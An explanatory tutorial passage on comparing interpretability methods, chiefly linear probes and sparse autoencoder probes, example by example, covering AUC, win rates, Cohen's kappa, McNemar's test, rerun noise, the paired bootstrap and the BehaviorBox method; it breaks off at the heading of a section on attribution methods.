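# Comparing interpretability methods example by example

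## Probes, sparse autoencoders and the scores that rank them

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. Some interpretability tools check whether a particular piece of information is present inside a language model, others split the model's internal state into parts that a person might be able to name, and others trace which components produced a given answer. To choose between two tools that serve the same purpose, researchers usually run both on a benchmark, a fixed collection of test problems, and compare their average scores. The averages show which tool did better overall, but researchers have to compare the results item by item to see whether the tools fail on the same sentences or whether a few odd datasets account for the winner's lead.

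The linear probe and the sparse autoencoder make a natural pair for such a comparison, because both start from the same raw material.

### Activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical model would split "She left her keys in the living room." into nine tokens, counting the full stop. The model then passes the tokens through a stack of layers. After each layer, each token has a vector of a few thousand numbers, called its activation.

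In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds something to the vector it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from layer $\ell-1$ to layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention term brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term transforms each token's vector separately, starting from $h'_\ell$, the vector after the attention term is added. So the activation at the full stop of the example can hold information about the living room. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) rely on this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* when they take only the activation at the last token of each text, because the model has processed everything before it by that point.

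Reading an activation one number at a time is seldom informative, because single units often respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers have had more success looking for directions, which are weighted combinations of many units.

### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a labelled property of the text. Suppose the property is whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", which is one of the tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues use. One collects sentences with and without the phrase, labels them $y=1$ and $y=0$, runs the model on all of them and saves the activations. The most common linear probe is logistic regression, which turns an activation $h$ into a probability:

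$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $w$ is a vector of weights as long as $h$, and $b$ is a single number. If $w \cdot h + b$ comes to 2 for the sentence about the keys, the probe gives it a probability of about 0.88. If it comes to 0, the probability is 0.5. Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[y_j \log p_j + (1-y_j)\log(1-p_j)\Big] + \alpha \lVert w \rVert_2^2 .$$

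The sum penalises confident wrong answers. The last term, the L2 penalty, keeps the weights small. This matters because, with a few thousand weights and perhaps fifty sentences, many choices of $w$ fit the training data perfectly, and many of those do badly on new sentences.

A probe that succeeds on new sentences shows that the property can be read from the activation. Barez and colleagues stress that this does not show that the model uses the property, which may be left over from earlier processing. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely correlates with the label. If most of the living-room sentences in the training data also mention a sofa, a probe that detects sofas will score well. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that probes are often kept linear because a more complex classifier may work out things the network never uses. This precaution is sensible,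 but a linear probe can still learn to detect sofas instead of living rooms.

Logistic regression on raw activations takes little compute and is well understood, so it is the usual baseline that a new method has to beat.

### Sparse autoencoders

Training a probe requires someone to name a concept in advance and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from unlabelled text, without concepts chosen beforehand. It is a second, much smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) treats a probe as a dictionary with a single entry, whose meaning the labels fix, and an SAE as a dictionary with thousands of entries that someone must label after training.

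The SAE has two halves. An encoder maps the activation to a long vector $z$, and a decoder maps $z$ back to an approximation $\hat h$ of the activation:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i .$$

Each of the $m$ entries of $z$ is a latent, and each latent has its own direction $d_i$. The function $f$ sets most latents to zero. One SAE that Kantamneni and colleagues use, built for Google's model Gemma 2, has about 131,000 latents, of which on average 114 are active on any one token. In the classic version, training minimises

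$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\Big].$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the absolute sizes of the latents, which pushes most of them towards zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Penalising the number of active latents directly would be preferable, but that number changes in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient-based training can't use it. Penalising sizes may also make a latent too small even when its concept is clearly present.

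Later designs work around this. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, uses a function called JumpReLU, which leaves a latent's value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training then penalises the number of active latents directly, using an approximation in place of the missing slope. The same paper uses "latent" for a unit of the SAE and "feature" for what the language model itself represents, whereas earlier work had used "feature" for both. The distinction is useful because a given latent may not correspond to a feature.

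Latents come without names, so researchers label them by automatic interpretation. They collect the texts on which a latent is most active and have a language model describe what those texts share. One latent in the SAE with 131,000 latents, for example, has the description "mentions of living rooms". Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, treat such a description as a hypothesis to be tested on texts that weren't used to write it. The useful tests are texts that almost fit the description, such as a sentence about a bedroom or one in which "living" and "room" occur far apart.

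### Building a probe from latents

An SAE probe is a probe whose inputs are SAE latents instead of the raw activation. The recipe of Kantamneni and colleagues begins by encoding every training sentence with the SAE. For each latent $i$, let $\mu_i^{+}$ be its mean value over the sentences with the label 1 and $\mu_i^{-}$ its mean value over those with the label 0. The recipe keeps the $k$ latents with the largest

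$$\lvert \mu_i^{+} - \mu_i^{-} \rvert$$

and fits logistic regression on those alone. In place of the L2 penalty it uses an L1 penalty, $\alpha\lVert w\rVert_1$, which tends to set some of the remaining weights to exactly zero.

In an invented example, the living-room latent averages 6.0 on sentences with the phrase and 0.1 on the others, a difference of 5.9. A latent for furniture averages 2.5 and 1.5, a difference of 1.0. A latent for full stops averages 9.0 on both, so it ranks last despite being the most active. The rule uses raw differences and ignores spread, so a latent with large, erratic values can outrank one with small, consistent values. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) still selects its latents this way.

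One argument for SAE probes is that they use few inputs. Kantamneni and colleagues try $k=16$ and $k=128$ latents, while a raw activation has thousands of coordinates. If a few latents capture the concept, the classifier has few weights to learn and is less likely to fit accidents of the training data, which should help most when examples are scarce or some labels are wrong. The latents also have descriptions, so someone who sees that a living-room probe relies on a latent for scientific equipment can remove it, whereas the coordinates of a raw activation offer nothing comparable to inspect.

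The case against follows from what the SAE leaves out. Write $e = h - \hat h$ for the part of the activation that it fails to rebuild, and take the direction $w$ of an ordinary probe. Then

$$w \cdot h = w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\,(w\cdot d_i) + w \cdot e .$$

An ordinary probe can use everything on the right-hand side. The SAE probe can weight its $k$ latents freely, but it can't use the other latents or $e$. It therefore misses part of any concept that lies partly in $e$ or is spread thinly over a thousand latents. SAE training does little to prevent this, because the loss measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activation as a whole. Leaving out a concept that accounts for a small part of the vector's length barely increases the loss, even if someone later wants to detect that concept.

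Absorption causes a subtler loss. Barez and colleagues describe a latent that activates on words beginning with S but not on "short", because a more specific latent for "short" has taken over part of its direction. An inactive latent is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing, as Lamsiyah and colleagues also note. An SAE probe can recover the information if the specific latent is also among the top $k$, but it may not be when $k$ is small and there are many specific latents.

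These arguments support opposite conclusions, and neither includes an estimate of how large the effect is, so Kantamneni and colleagues tested the two kinds of probe on 113 datasets.

### Accuracy, AUC and win rate

Accuracy is the share of examples that a classifier labels correctly when any probability above a threshold, usually 0.5, counts as a yes. It varies with the threshold, and it can be misleadingly high when one class is much more common than the other. If 95% of the sentences are negative, a classifier that always answers "no" has 95% accuracy.

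AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5 is chance. For example, a probe might give three positive sentences the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two negative sentences 0.6 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, it classifies three of the five correctly, an accuracy of 60%. At a threshold of 0.35, the same probe has an accuracy of 80%. Its AUC is 0.83 at both thresholds, because five of the six pairs of a positive and a negative are in the right order.

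The AUC also breaks down by example. The positive sentences with scores 0.9 and 0.8 each outrank both negatives, and the one with 0.4 outranks one of the two. The fractions of negatives outranked are therefore 1, 1 and 0.5, which average to 0.83 again. Only the sentence with score 0.4 lowers the AUC.

Two common summaries of results across several datasets are the mean AUC and the win rate, which is the share of datasets on which one method scores higher than the other. *Warped-Linear Models for Time Series Classification* (2017) counts only strict wins and reports ties separately, while *Better by Default* (2024) counts a tie as half a win. Mean AUC and win rate can rank two methods differently, as these invented figures show.

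| | Logistic regression on activations (AUC) | SAE probe (AUC) | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 0.90 | 0.92 | SAE probe |
| Dataset B | 0.85 | 0.86 | SAE probe |
| Dataset C | 0.95 | 0.71 | Logistic regression |
| Mean AUC | 0.90 | 0.83 | Logistic regression |
| Win rate | 33% | 67% | SAE probe |

The win rate counts a 0.01 lead on dataset B and a 0.24 gap on dataset C as one win each, whereas the gap on C determines which method has the higher mean. For someone who must commit to a single method for all future tasks, the mean is probably the better guide, because a failure like the one on C is serious. Someone who can try both methods on each task is better off ignoring the bottom two rows, because choosing the better method for each dataset would give a mean of 0.91, higher than either method alone, if validation data identified the right one each time.

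When more methods are compared, there are more ways for their rankings to disagree. Painsky (2026), in *Who is the Winning Algorithm?*, imagines three algorithms tested on five datasets. Algorithm A comes first once and second four times, while algorithm B comes first twice and third three times. B has more wins, but A has the better average rank, 1.8 against 2.2. Painsky proposes using the full rankings to estimate how likely each algorithm is to win on the next dataset. This is a reasonable aim, but it leaves out how much an algorithm wins by.

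### Levels of comparison

One can compare two methods at six levels, each suited to a different question. Averages over datasets are only one place to start breaking down a score.

| Level | One item | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A labelled sentence | Do the two methods make the same mistakes? |
| Dataset | A collection of sentences labelled for one task | On which tasks does each method do better? |
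| Concept | A property such as "mentions coffee" | Which properties can a method detect, or bring about in the model's output? |
| Feature | A latent together with its description | Is this latent active where its description implies? |
| Prompt | An input and the model's response to it | Does an explanation that holds on average hold here? |
| Model | A language model | Does the ranking of methods carry over to another model? |

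The same text can be used as an example or a prompt. Researchers use an example, which has a correct label, to test whether a classifier finds that label, and a prompt to explain how the model itself processes the text. In research on circuits (subsets of a model's components said to perform a task), Barez and colleagues make a related distinction between researchers who look for the circuit behind a whole capability, and judge it on a dataset of queries, and those who look for the circuit behind the response to a single query.

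At the dataset level, *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) points out that the ranking of classifiers on one dataset may reverse completely on another. Many studies cover several levels. For example, Bhalla and colleagues try to steer four language models towards ten topics, such as chess, coffee and snow, so readers can group the scores by topic or by model.

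Moving between dataset-level and example-level results also changes how much each dataset counts. In Kantamneni and colleagues' collection, the smallest test sets have about 100 examples and the average has 1,945. Pooling all the examples would let the largest datasets dominate the total, whereas averaging one AUC per dataset counts a set of 100 examples as much as a set of several thousand.

The model level is the hardest to fill. Probes and SAEs need access to activations, which outside researchers have only for open-weight models, whose developers have published the parameters. Training a full set of SAEs is also expensive, so most groups rely on the public collections for Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Barez and colleagues note that most of the evidence on how SAE designs compare comes from these two model families, and that nobody has yet established how far it applies to others.

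## How to compare two methods on the same examples

Suppose that a linear probe and an SAE probe each classify 90% of the same 1,000 sentences correctly. If they fail on the same 100 sentences, replacing one probe with the other changes nothing. If they fail on different sentences, each could in principle make up for the other's mistakes. A table of average scores looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, one can compare the two methods item by item in six steps:

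1. Run both methods on the same test items.
2. Set a threshold for each method on separate data, so that both have the same false-positive rate (the share of negative items that a method wrongly flags).
3. Count the items that both methods get right, that only one gets right, and that neither gets right.
4. Test whether chance could explain the difference between them.
5. Read the disagreement set, the items on which the two methods give different answers, and form a hypothesis about what separates them.
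6. Check that hypothesis on fresh data.

### Shared items and matched thresholds

Testing both methods on the same examples removes a lot of noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with an exam. If one model scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. If both take the same exam, the ten-point difference is stronger evidence. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming questions, two language models with accuracies near 50% must differ by about 11 points to reach significance at the 5% level if the analysis treats their scores as unrelated. Comparing them question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over several answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

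The usual threshold of 0.5 may be stricter for one method than for another. If two probes rank all sentences in the same order but one gives higher probabilities throughout, they will disagree on every sentence that one scores above 0.5 and the other scores below it. Someone reading those sentences would look for a difference in what the probes detect, when the probes differ only in scale.

Matching the false-positive rates removes this difference. With 400 negative validation sentences and a target of 5%, each method's threshold goes between its 20th and 21st highest scores on those sentences. A target of 1% leaves only four sentences above the threshold, so its position depends heavily on a few unusual cases. The thresholds must also come from data outside the test set, because otherwise they will fit chance features of that set. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) go further in *Building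 Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, drawing their validation and test data from different distributions. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and each threshold is chosen to minimise a weighted sum of false alarms and misses. This suits a developer who knows how much each kind of error matters. Matched rates are easier to interpret when the aim is to find out where two methods differ. The rates may differ on the test data, so it helps to report them there too.

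A comparison by Shin (2026), in *Exposure is not manifestation*, shows what can happen without matching. Shin tests two ways of detecting behaviours such as sycophancy in 720 replies from language models. One is a probe on the activations of a small model with 146 million parameters, and the other is a much larger language model that judges each reply with a yes or no. Their answers give this table:

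| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 484 | 39 |
| Probe wrong | 170 | 27 |

The judge alone is right on 170 replies and the probe alone on 39, mostly because the probe raises more false alarms. Shin's other figures imply that the probe flags 123 of the 495 negative replies, whereas the judge flags 2. A higher threshold for the probe would have removed many of those false alarms. On the 225 positive replies, the judge alone is right on 47 and the probe alone on 37, but this comparison favors the probe because its low threshold also helps it catch positives. Without matched thresholds, neither set of counts shows clearly how the two methods differ.

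### The two-by-two table

Write $a$ for the number of items that both methods get right, $b$ for those that only method A gets right, $c$ for those that only method B gets right, and $d$ for those that both get wrong. When there are only two possible answers, $b+c$ is the size of the disagreement set, because two methods that are both wrong must have given the same wrong answer. Here are two invented results for 1,000 items, with both methods at 90% in each:

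| | Both right ($a$) | Only A right ($b$) | Only B right ($c$) | Both wrong ($d$) | Oracle accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the errors shared | 850 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 95% | 0.44 |
| Nine in ten errors shared | 890 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 91% | 0.89 |

The oracle is a hypothetical rule that chooses the better method for each item, so it fails only on items where both methods fail. Its accuracy is $(a+b+c)/N$, where $N$ is the number of items.

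Cohen's kappa measures how far the two methods' successes and failures coincide beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. It is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $p_{\text{obs}} = (a+d)/N$ is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share one would expect if their errors were independent. Two methods with 90% accuracy would coincide on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ of the items by chance. When they share half of their errors they coincide on 0.90, so kappa is $0.08/0.18 = 0.44$. When they share nine in ten, they coincide on 0.98, and kappa is $0.16/0.18 = 0.89$. The correction is necessary because 90% and 98% both look like strong agreement.

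*Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced this use of kappa, under the name "error consistency", to compare image classifiers with people. In *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, kappa between models and people ranges from 0.15 to 0.45. Two probes with a kappa of 0.44 are therefore about as similar, by this measure, as people and the most human-like vision models.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa more concretely. If two methods have the same accuracy, kappa is the share of items on which one would have to copy the other's result to produce the observed overlap, assuming their results on the remaining items are independent. A kappa of 0.44 corresponds to copying on 44% of the items.

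This reading fails when the accuracies differ greatly, because the errors then cannot all coincide. In Shin's table, the judge is right on 90.8% of the replies and the probe on 72.6%, and kappa is 0.08. Even if the judge had erred only where the probe did, kappa would have been no higher than 0.42. If one method makes no mistakes, kappa is zero however good the other is. Kappa is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, its 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items, so a value of 0.44 from a few hundred sentences is hard to distinguish from 0.5.

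### McNemar's test

Items on which both methods succeed or both fail give no information about which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only $b$ and $c$. If the methods are equally accurate, each single win is as likely to go to A as to B, like the toss of a fair coin. The usual statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level.

A lead of two percentage points for A over B on 1,000 items can be marginal or overwhelming evidence, even if each method's accuracy is the same in both cases. If A alone is right on 60 items and B alone on 40, the statistic is $20^2/100 = 4.0$, which is barely significant. If A alone is right on 20 items and B alone on none, the statistic is 20, and the exact probability of a result this one-sided is $2 \times (1/2)^{20}$, or about 0.000002.

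The same thing happens with real data. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) compares ways of combining several trained models into one. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, its method leads a rival by only 0.36 points, less than the width of the confidence interval around its own accuracy. But it correctly classifies 58 images that the rival gets wrong, while the rival correctly classifies only 22 that it gets wrong, and the test gives $p = 0.00007$.

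The statistic above relies on an approximation. For small samples, the traditional advice is to use an exact version, which adds up the probabilities of all splits at least as uneven as the observed one. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) advises against the exact version because it is too cautious. Across 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 items, its false alarm rate always stayed below 4% at a nominal 5% level, so it also misses real differences. The paper recommends the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in the same scenarios. For a split of 60 against 40, the exact p-value is 0.057 and the mid-p value is 0.046, so the result is significant at the 5% level only with the mid-p version.

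No version of the test can provide strong evidence when the two methods disagree on only a few examples. If they disagree on five and all five favour A, the exact p-value is 0.0625, so at least six disagreements are needed for a p-value below 0.05. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025), which compares two language models in several languages and contexts, omits the test wherever there are fewer than five disagreements. This problem often arises when researchers split a dataset into subgroups. A test set of 1,000 sentences may contain only 40 with a double negation, and two good probes may disagree on three of those. The result for such a subgroup can suggest a hypothesis for a larger test, but it is almost no evidence by itself.

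Splitting the data also increases the number of tests. *Joint Null-Space Projection* runs sixteen, so it requires each p-value to be below $0.05/16 = 0.0031$. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six language models on 1,497 shared questions by fitting a single statistical model to all the scores. In that comparison, rankings of individual pairs are reliable only when the analysis accounts for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons.

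The test also assumes that the items are independent. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, compare SAE probes with ordinary probes partly on answers to factual questions, with five sampled answers per question. A probe that misjudges one answer may well misjudge the other four, so the five results carry less information than results from five different questions. Tillman and Mossing ensure that no question appears in both the training and test sets. A significance test would also need to account for the grouping of answers by question, for instance by resampling whole questions, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases of one question.

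McNemar's test only detects whether one method succeeds more often than the other, so two methods can behave differently and still produce a high p-value. If each method succeeds on 50 items where the other fails, McNemar's statistic is zero even though the methods disagree on 100 items. To find out whether those 100 disagreements reflect a real difference, one needs to know how many items a method disagrees with itself on when rerun.

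### The rerun noise floor

Training often involves chance, such as random starting weights or the order of the examples, so two runs of the same method can give different answers on many items and still have almost the same accuracy. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) measured this with BERT, an early family of language models, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Two runs of the same BERT-Base model with different random seeds in the final training stage differed on about 8% of the items, although their accuracies differed by only 0.1 points. In a single comparison between BERT-Base and the larger BERT-Large, BERT-Large did better on 7% of the items and worse on 4.5%. Those 4.5% are mostly noise, so they are poor evidence of what larger models get wrong.

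Rerunning each method gives a baseline for the comparison. One trains methods A and B twice each, counts the disagreements between the two runs of each method, and then counts those between A and B. Only the disagreements between A and B in excess of the baseline need an explanation. As a similar check, *A Calibrated Instrument* compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be due to chance.

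What to vary between runs depends on the method. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty has a single best solution, so changing the random seed hardly matters, and each run should use a different sample of training sentences instead. The seed does affect the results of training SAEs and non-linear probes. Kramár and colleagues found enough variation between seeds to recommend training many probes and keeping the one that does best on validation data. This complicates comparisons, because if one method gets a hundred attempts and the other gets one, any lead the first method has comes partly from the extra attempts.

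With enough runs, one can estimate how many items a method really does worse on. Zhong and colleagues trained ten sets of models at each size and recorded how often each size got each item right. BERT-Large's accuracy was at least 40 percentage points lower than that of the much smaller BERT-Mini on 4.2% of the items. To see how many such items chance would produce, they compared two groups, each with five large and five small models. Any difference between these groups was noise, since they had the same make-up, and a gap of that size appeared on only 0.35% of the items. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the larger model is truly worse on at least about 4% of the items, even though its overall accuracy is 10 points higher.

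### Disagreements near the threshold

Even a disagreement that persists across reruns may be trivial. If one probe gives a sentence a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.49, a threshold of 0.5 produces different labels, but both probabilities indicate high uncertainty.

Comparing two methods' confidence on each example can change how we interpret their disagreements. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model's own answers with those of a linear probe on its activations. Asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, for example, a model may favour "yes" while the probe favours "no". Earlier researchers had likened such cases to lying, because they thought the model held the right answer internally and gave another. Liu and colleagues looked at how confident the model and the probe were on each question. When the two disagreed on BoolQ,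 a set of yes-or-no questions, or SciQ, a set of science exam questions, at least one of them was usually uncertain.

The exception was CREAK, a set of true and false claims. There the probe was often confidently right while the model was confidently wrong, but the probe also made many errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts might have changed the results on CREAK, and their models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, are now very old. One can run the same check on newer models by recounting $b$ and $c$ without the items on which either score is close to its threshold. If few disagreements remain, the two methods differ mainly in how they handle uncertain cases.

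### Oracle accuracy and real ensembles

An oracle's accuracy is an upper bound that real combinations of methods seldom reach, because the oracle uses the correct answers to choose between methods. For example, if two methods answer yes-or-no questions by independent coin tosses, each is right half the time. An oracle choosing between them is right 75% of the time, but no rule for combining their answers can do better than 50%.

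In Shin's data, the oracle would be right on 96.3% of the replies, against 90.8% for the judge alone. Shin tries two simple ways to combine the judge and the probe. Flagging a reply if either method flags it catches 88% of the positives, up from 72% for the judge alone, but the probe's false alarms lower the accuracy to 78.9%. Flagging a reply only if both methods flag it gives no false alarms, but the accuracy is 84.6%. Both rules are less accurate than the judge alone, but either may suit someone who cares much more about one kind of error, which is how Shin presents them.

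Combinations that use confidence can do better. Liu and colleagues take a weighted average of the probabilities from the probe and the model's own answer, choosing the weight on 500 validation examples. On SciQ with GPT-J, the model's answers are right 84.1% of the time, the probe's 88.6% and the average's 90.5%. On BoolQ the gain over the probe is only 0.2 points, and in two of the six model-dataset pairs there is no gain. Kramár and colleagues accept the probe's answer when its score is very high or very low, and pass the remaining cases, about 8% of the total, to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination has a lower error rate than either classifier alone, though with wide error bars. Here the probe's score helps to predict when the probe is likely to be wrong, which is information the oracle has by definition.

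### Reading the disagreement set

The disagreement set is useful because items without disagreement can hide a real difference. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) test whether a language model's activations contain information about the correctness of its own answers that another model's activations lack. They train one probe on the model's own activations and another on those of a different model reading the same question. Both probes predict whether the first model will answer correctly. On the full test sets, the probe trained on the first model's activations has no consistent advantage.

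However, the three open-weight models in the study are right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe on Gemma's activations can predict Llama's success fairly well by predicting Gemma's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On the factual questions in this subset, probes on the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%, which appeared in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They had no advantage on mathematical questions.

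A subset like this can also distort a comparison. On these questions, one model's success means the other's failure, so information in the other model's activations about its own success, which would normally help the probe, misleads it. Part of the 5% may come from this. The lack of any advantage in mathematics is some evidence against this explanation, but it isn't decisive, because the activations may contain less of this information there. Ashuach and colleagues avoid a worse distortion by training on the full data. A probe trained only on the subset could learn to predict the other model's success and reverse the answer.

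When the items are sentences, one can read them, but people easily find misleading patterns in small collections of text. If 30 of the 50 sentences that only A gets right contain a negation, but so do 60% of all the sentences, the count is no evidence that negation explains the difference. It helps to read a random sample instead of the most striking cases, to hide which method was right, and to mix in sentences on which the methods agree, which shows how common the pattern is elsewhere.

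Some disagreements come from errors in the labels. A method that correctly classifies a mislabelled sentence is marked wrong, and the other method gets a single win for its mistake. If 1% of 1,000 labels are wrong, those ten sentences could make up half of a set of 20 disagreements. Zhong and colleagues examined items that BERT-Mini nearly always got right and BERT-Large nearly always got wrong. Wrong or debatable labels were more common among these items, though some of the labels were sound. CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, also contains mislabelled sentences. Items on which both methods are marked wrong are also worth reading, since two methods that agree with each other but not with the label may both be right.

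Any explanation that comes out of this reading needs a test on data that played no part in suggesting it. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), for example, uses two criteria to test whether a latent in one SAE has a counterpart in another SAE trained with a different random seed. One criterion measures error at the SAE's layer, and the other measures error in the output of the vision model that the SAE was trained on. The study selected eight pairs of latents on which the criteria disagreed in the same direction in both halves of two separate image sets. Only one of the eight disagreements persisted on a third image set. When a search covers many candidates, some will pass several checks by luck, and the checks used to select them can't reveal which ones.

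A hypothesis about sentences can be tested on new sentences written to isolate the suspected cause. If method A seems better at negation, one can write pairs of sentences that differ only in a negation, have someone who doesn't know the hypothesis label them, and repeat McNemar's test on only the new sentences.

### Scores without a threshold

AUC depends on how a method orders pairs of a positive and a negative item, so the comparison counts pairs instead of single items. Method A is the probe from the earlier AUC example, which gave three positive sentences the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two negatives 0.6 and 0.1. Method B gives the same positives 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6, and the negatives 0.5 and 0.2. Both methods order five of the six pairs correctly, so both have an AUC of 0.83, but A's mistake involves the third positive and B's involves the second. In the two-by-two table for pairs, both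 are right on four, each alone is right on one, and both are wrong on none. If no scores are tied, the difference in AUC is $(b-c)$ divided by the number of pairs.

McNemar's test does not work on this table because it counts each pair as separate evidence, and each passage appears in many pairs. Tillman and Mossing's test set for harassment has 149 positives and 373 negatives, so its 522 passages form 55,577 pairs. One odd passage can distort the results for hundreds of them.

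The usual solution is the paired bootstrap. Each repetition draws 149 positives and 373 negatives at random from the test set with replacement, so some passages appear several times and others not at all. It then computes the AUC of both methods on this sample and records the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the lead is significant at the 5% level. Both methods must use the same sample in each repetition, because otherwise the benefit of shared items is lost.

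Wang illustrates this with two versions of a language model trained from the same starting point and tested on 500 programming tasks. An unpaired bootstrap hardly distinguishes them. With pairing, the difference is 1.7 times its standard error, just short of the usual cut-off of 1.96. Averaging each task's result over five successive stages of training reduces the noise from individual runs and raises this ratio to 3.5. The bootstrap alone does not account for that noise, because it resamples only the tasks, not the trained models.

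Both methods should also produce scores of the same kind. An AUC can be computed from yes-or-no verdicts, but any two items with the same verdict are tied. In Shin's test of which replies came from a prompt designed to induce a behaviour, the probe's continuous score had an AUC of 0.80 and the judge's verdicts had an AUC of 0.72, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. When the judge instead gave a confidence score in answer to a question specific to that task, its AUC was 0.83 and the difference was no longer significant. The probe's apparent lead depended on the form of the judge's answers and the question it was given.

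Comparing rankings requires another measure. If two methods rank the words of a sentence by importance, for example, one can count the words that appear in the top $k$ of both rankings.

### BehaviorBox

Reading disagreements by hand is too slow for millions of words. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) automate the search for contexts in which two systems differ. They built the method to compare language models by how well each predicts the next word in existing text.

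BehaviorBox starts from about 80 million words of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles. Longformer, a separate language model, turns each word in its context into a vector of 768 numbers. Tjuatja and Neubig append the probabilities that the two models under comparison gave to the word, then train an SAE with 3,000 latents on the resulting 770-number vectors. The SAE could reconstruct these vectors well without encoding the two probabilities, so they scale up the probabilities until these account for 70% of a vector's magnitude. A latent can then respond to a combination such as "an exclamation mark after an emotional statement, which model A predicts better than model B".

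For each latent, the method collects up to 50 of the words that activate it most. It keeps the latent only if the models' probabilities for those words have a median difference above 0.1 or a typical ratio above about 2.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another language model, describes what the words have in common and then checks its description. Tjuatja and Neubig correct slightly inaccurate descriptions and discard groups of words that make no sense.

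The 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2, two families of open-weight models, have almost the same perplexity (9.86 and 9.80), a measure of how badly a model predicts text on average. The 13-billion-parameter versions are just as close. Yet BehaviorBox found more distinct differences between these families than in any of the other comparisons. Llama was better at predicting tabs and quotation marks in many contexts, while OLMo was better at other kinds of white space, semicolons and some commas. A model can also have a worse average but predict text better in more of the contexts where the two models differ. The chat version of Llama 2 has a much worse perplexity (13.91) than the original, but it predicted text better in 17 of the 26 contexts where BehaviorBox found a difference between them.

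Tjuatja and Neubig also tested their findings on new text. They had the 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama and OLMo generate text freely, took 500 texts from each, and tested eight predictions about which strings each model would produce more often. Six of the predicted differences were significant. OLMo was also expected to produce the HTML code for a "less than" sign more often, but that difference was not significant. The old spelling "to-morrow", which Llama predicts better, did not occur in the sample. In a larger set of 5,000 texts from each model, it occurred 20 times in Llama's and never in OLMo's. This is a reasonable test of whether the differences extend beyond the original corpus, but it covers only differences tied to a particular string. A description such as "informal speech in literary text" is harder to check by counting.

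The two appended numbers do not have to be word probabilities. You could probably replace them with the scores that two probes give a sentence, together with its label, and look for groups of sentences on which one probe does better. But most labelled datasets have only a few thousand examples, and an SAE with 3,000 latents would easily find groups in them that exist by chance.

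## Attribution methods that disagree about the same prediction

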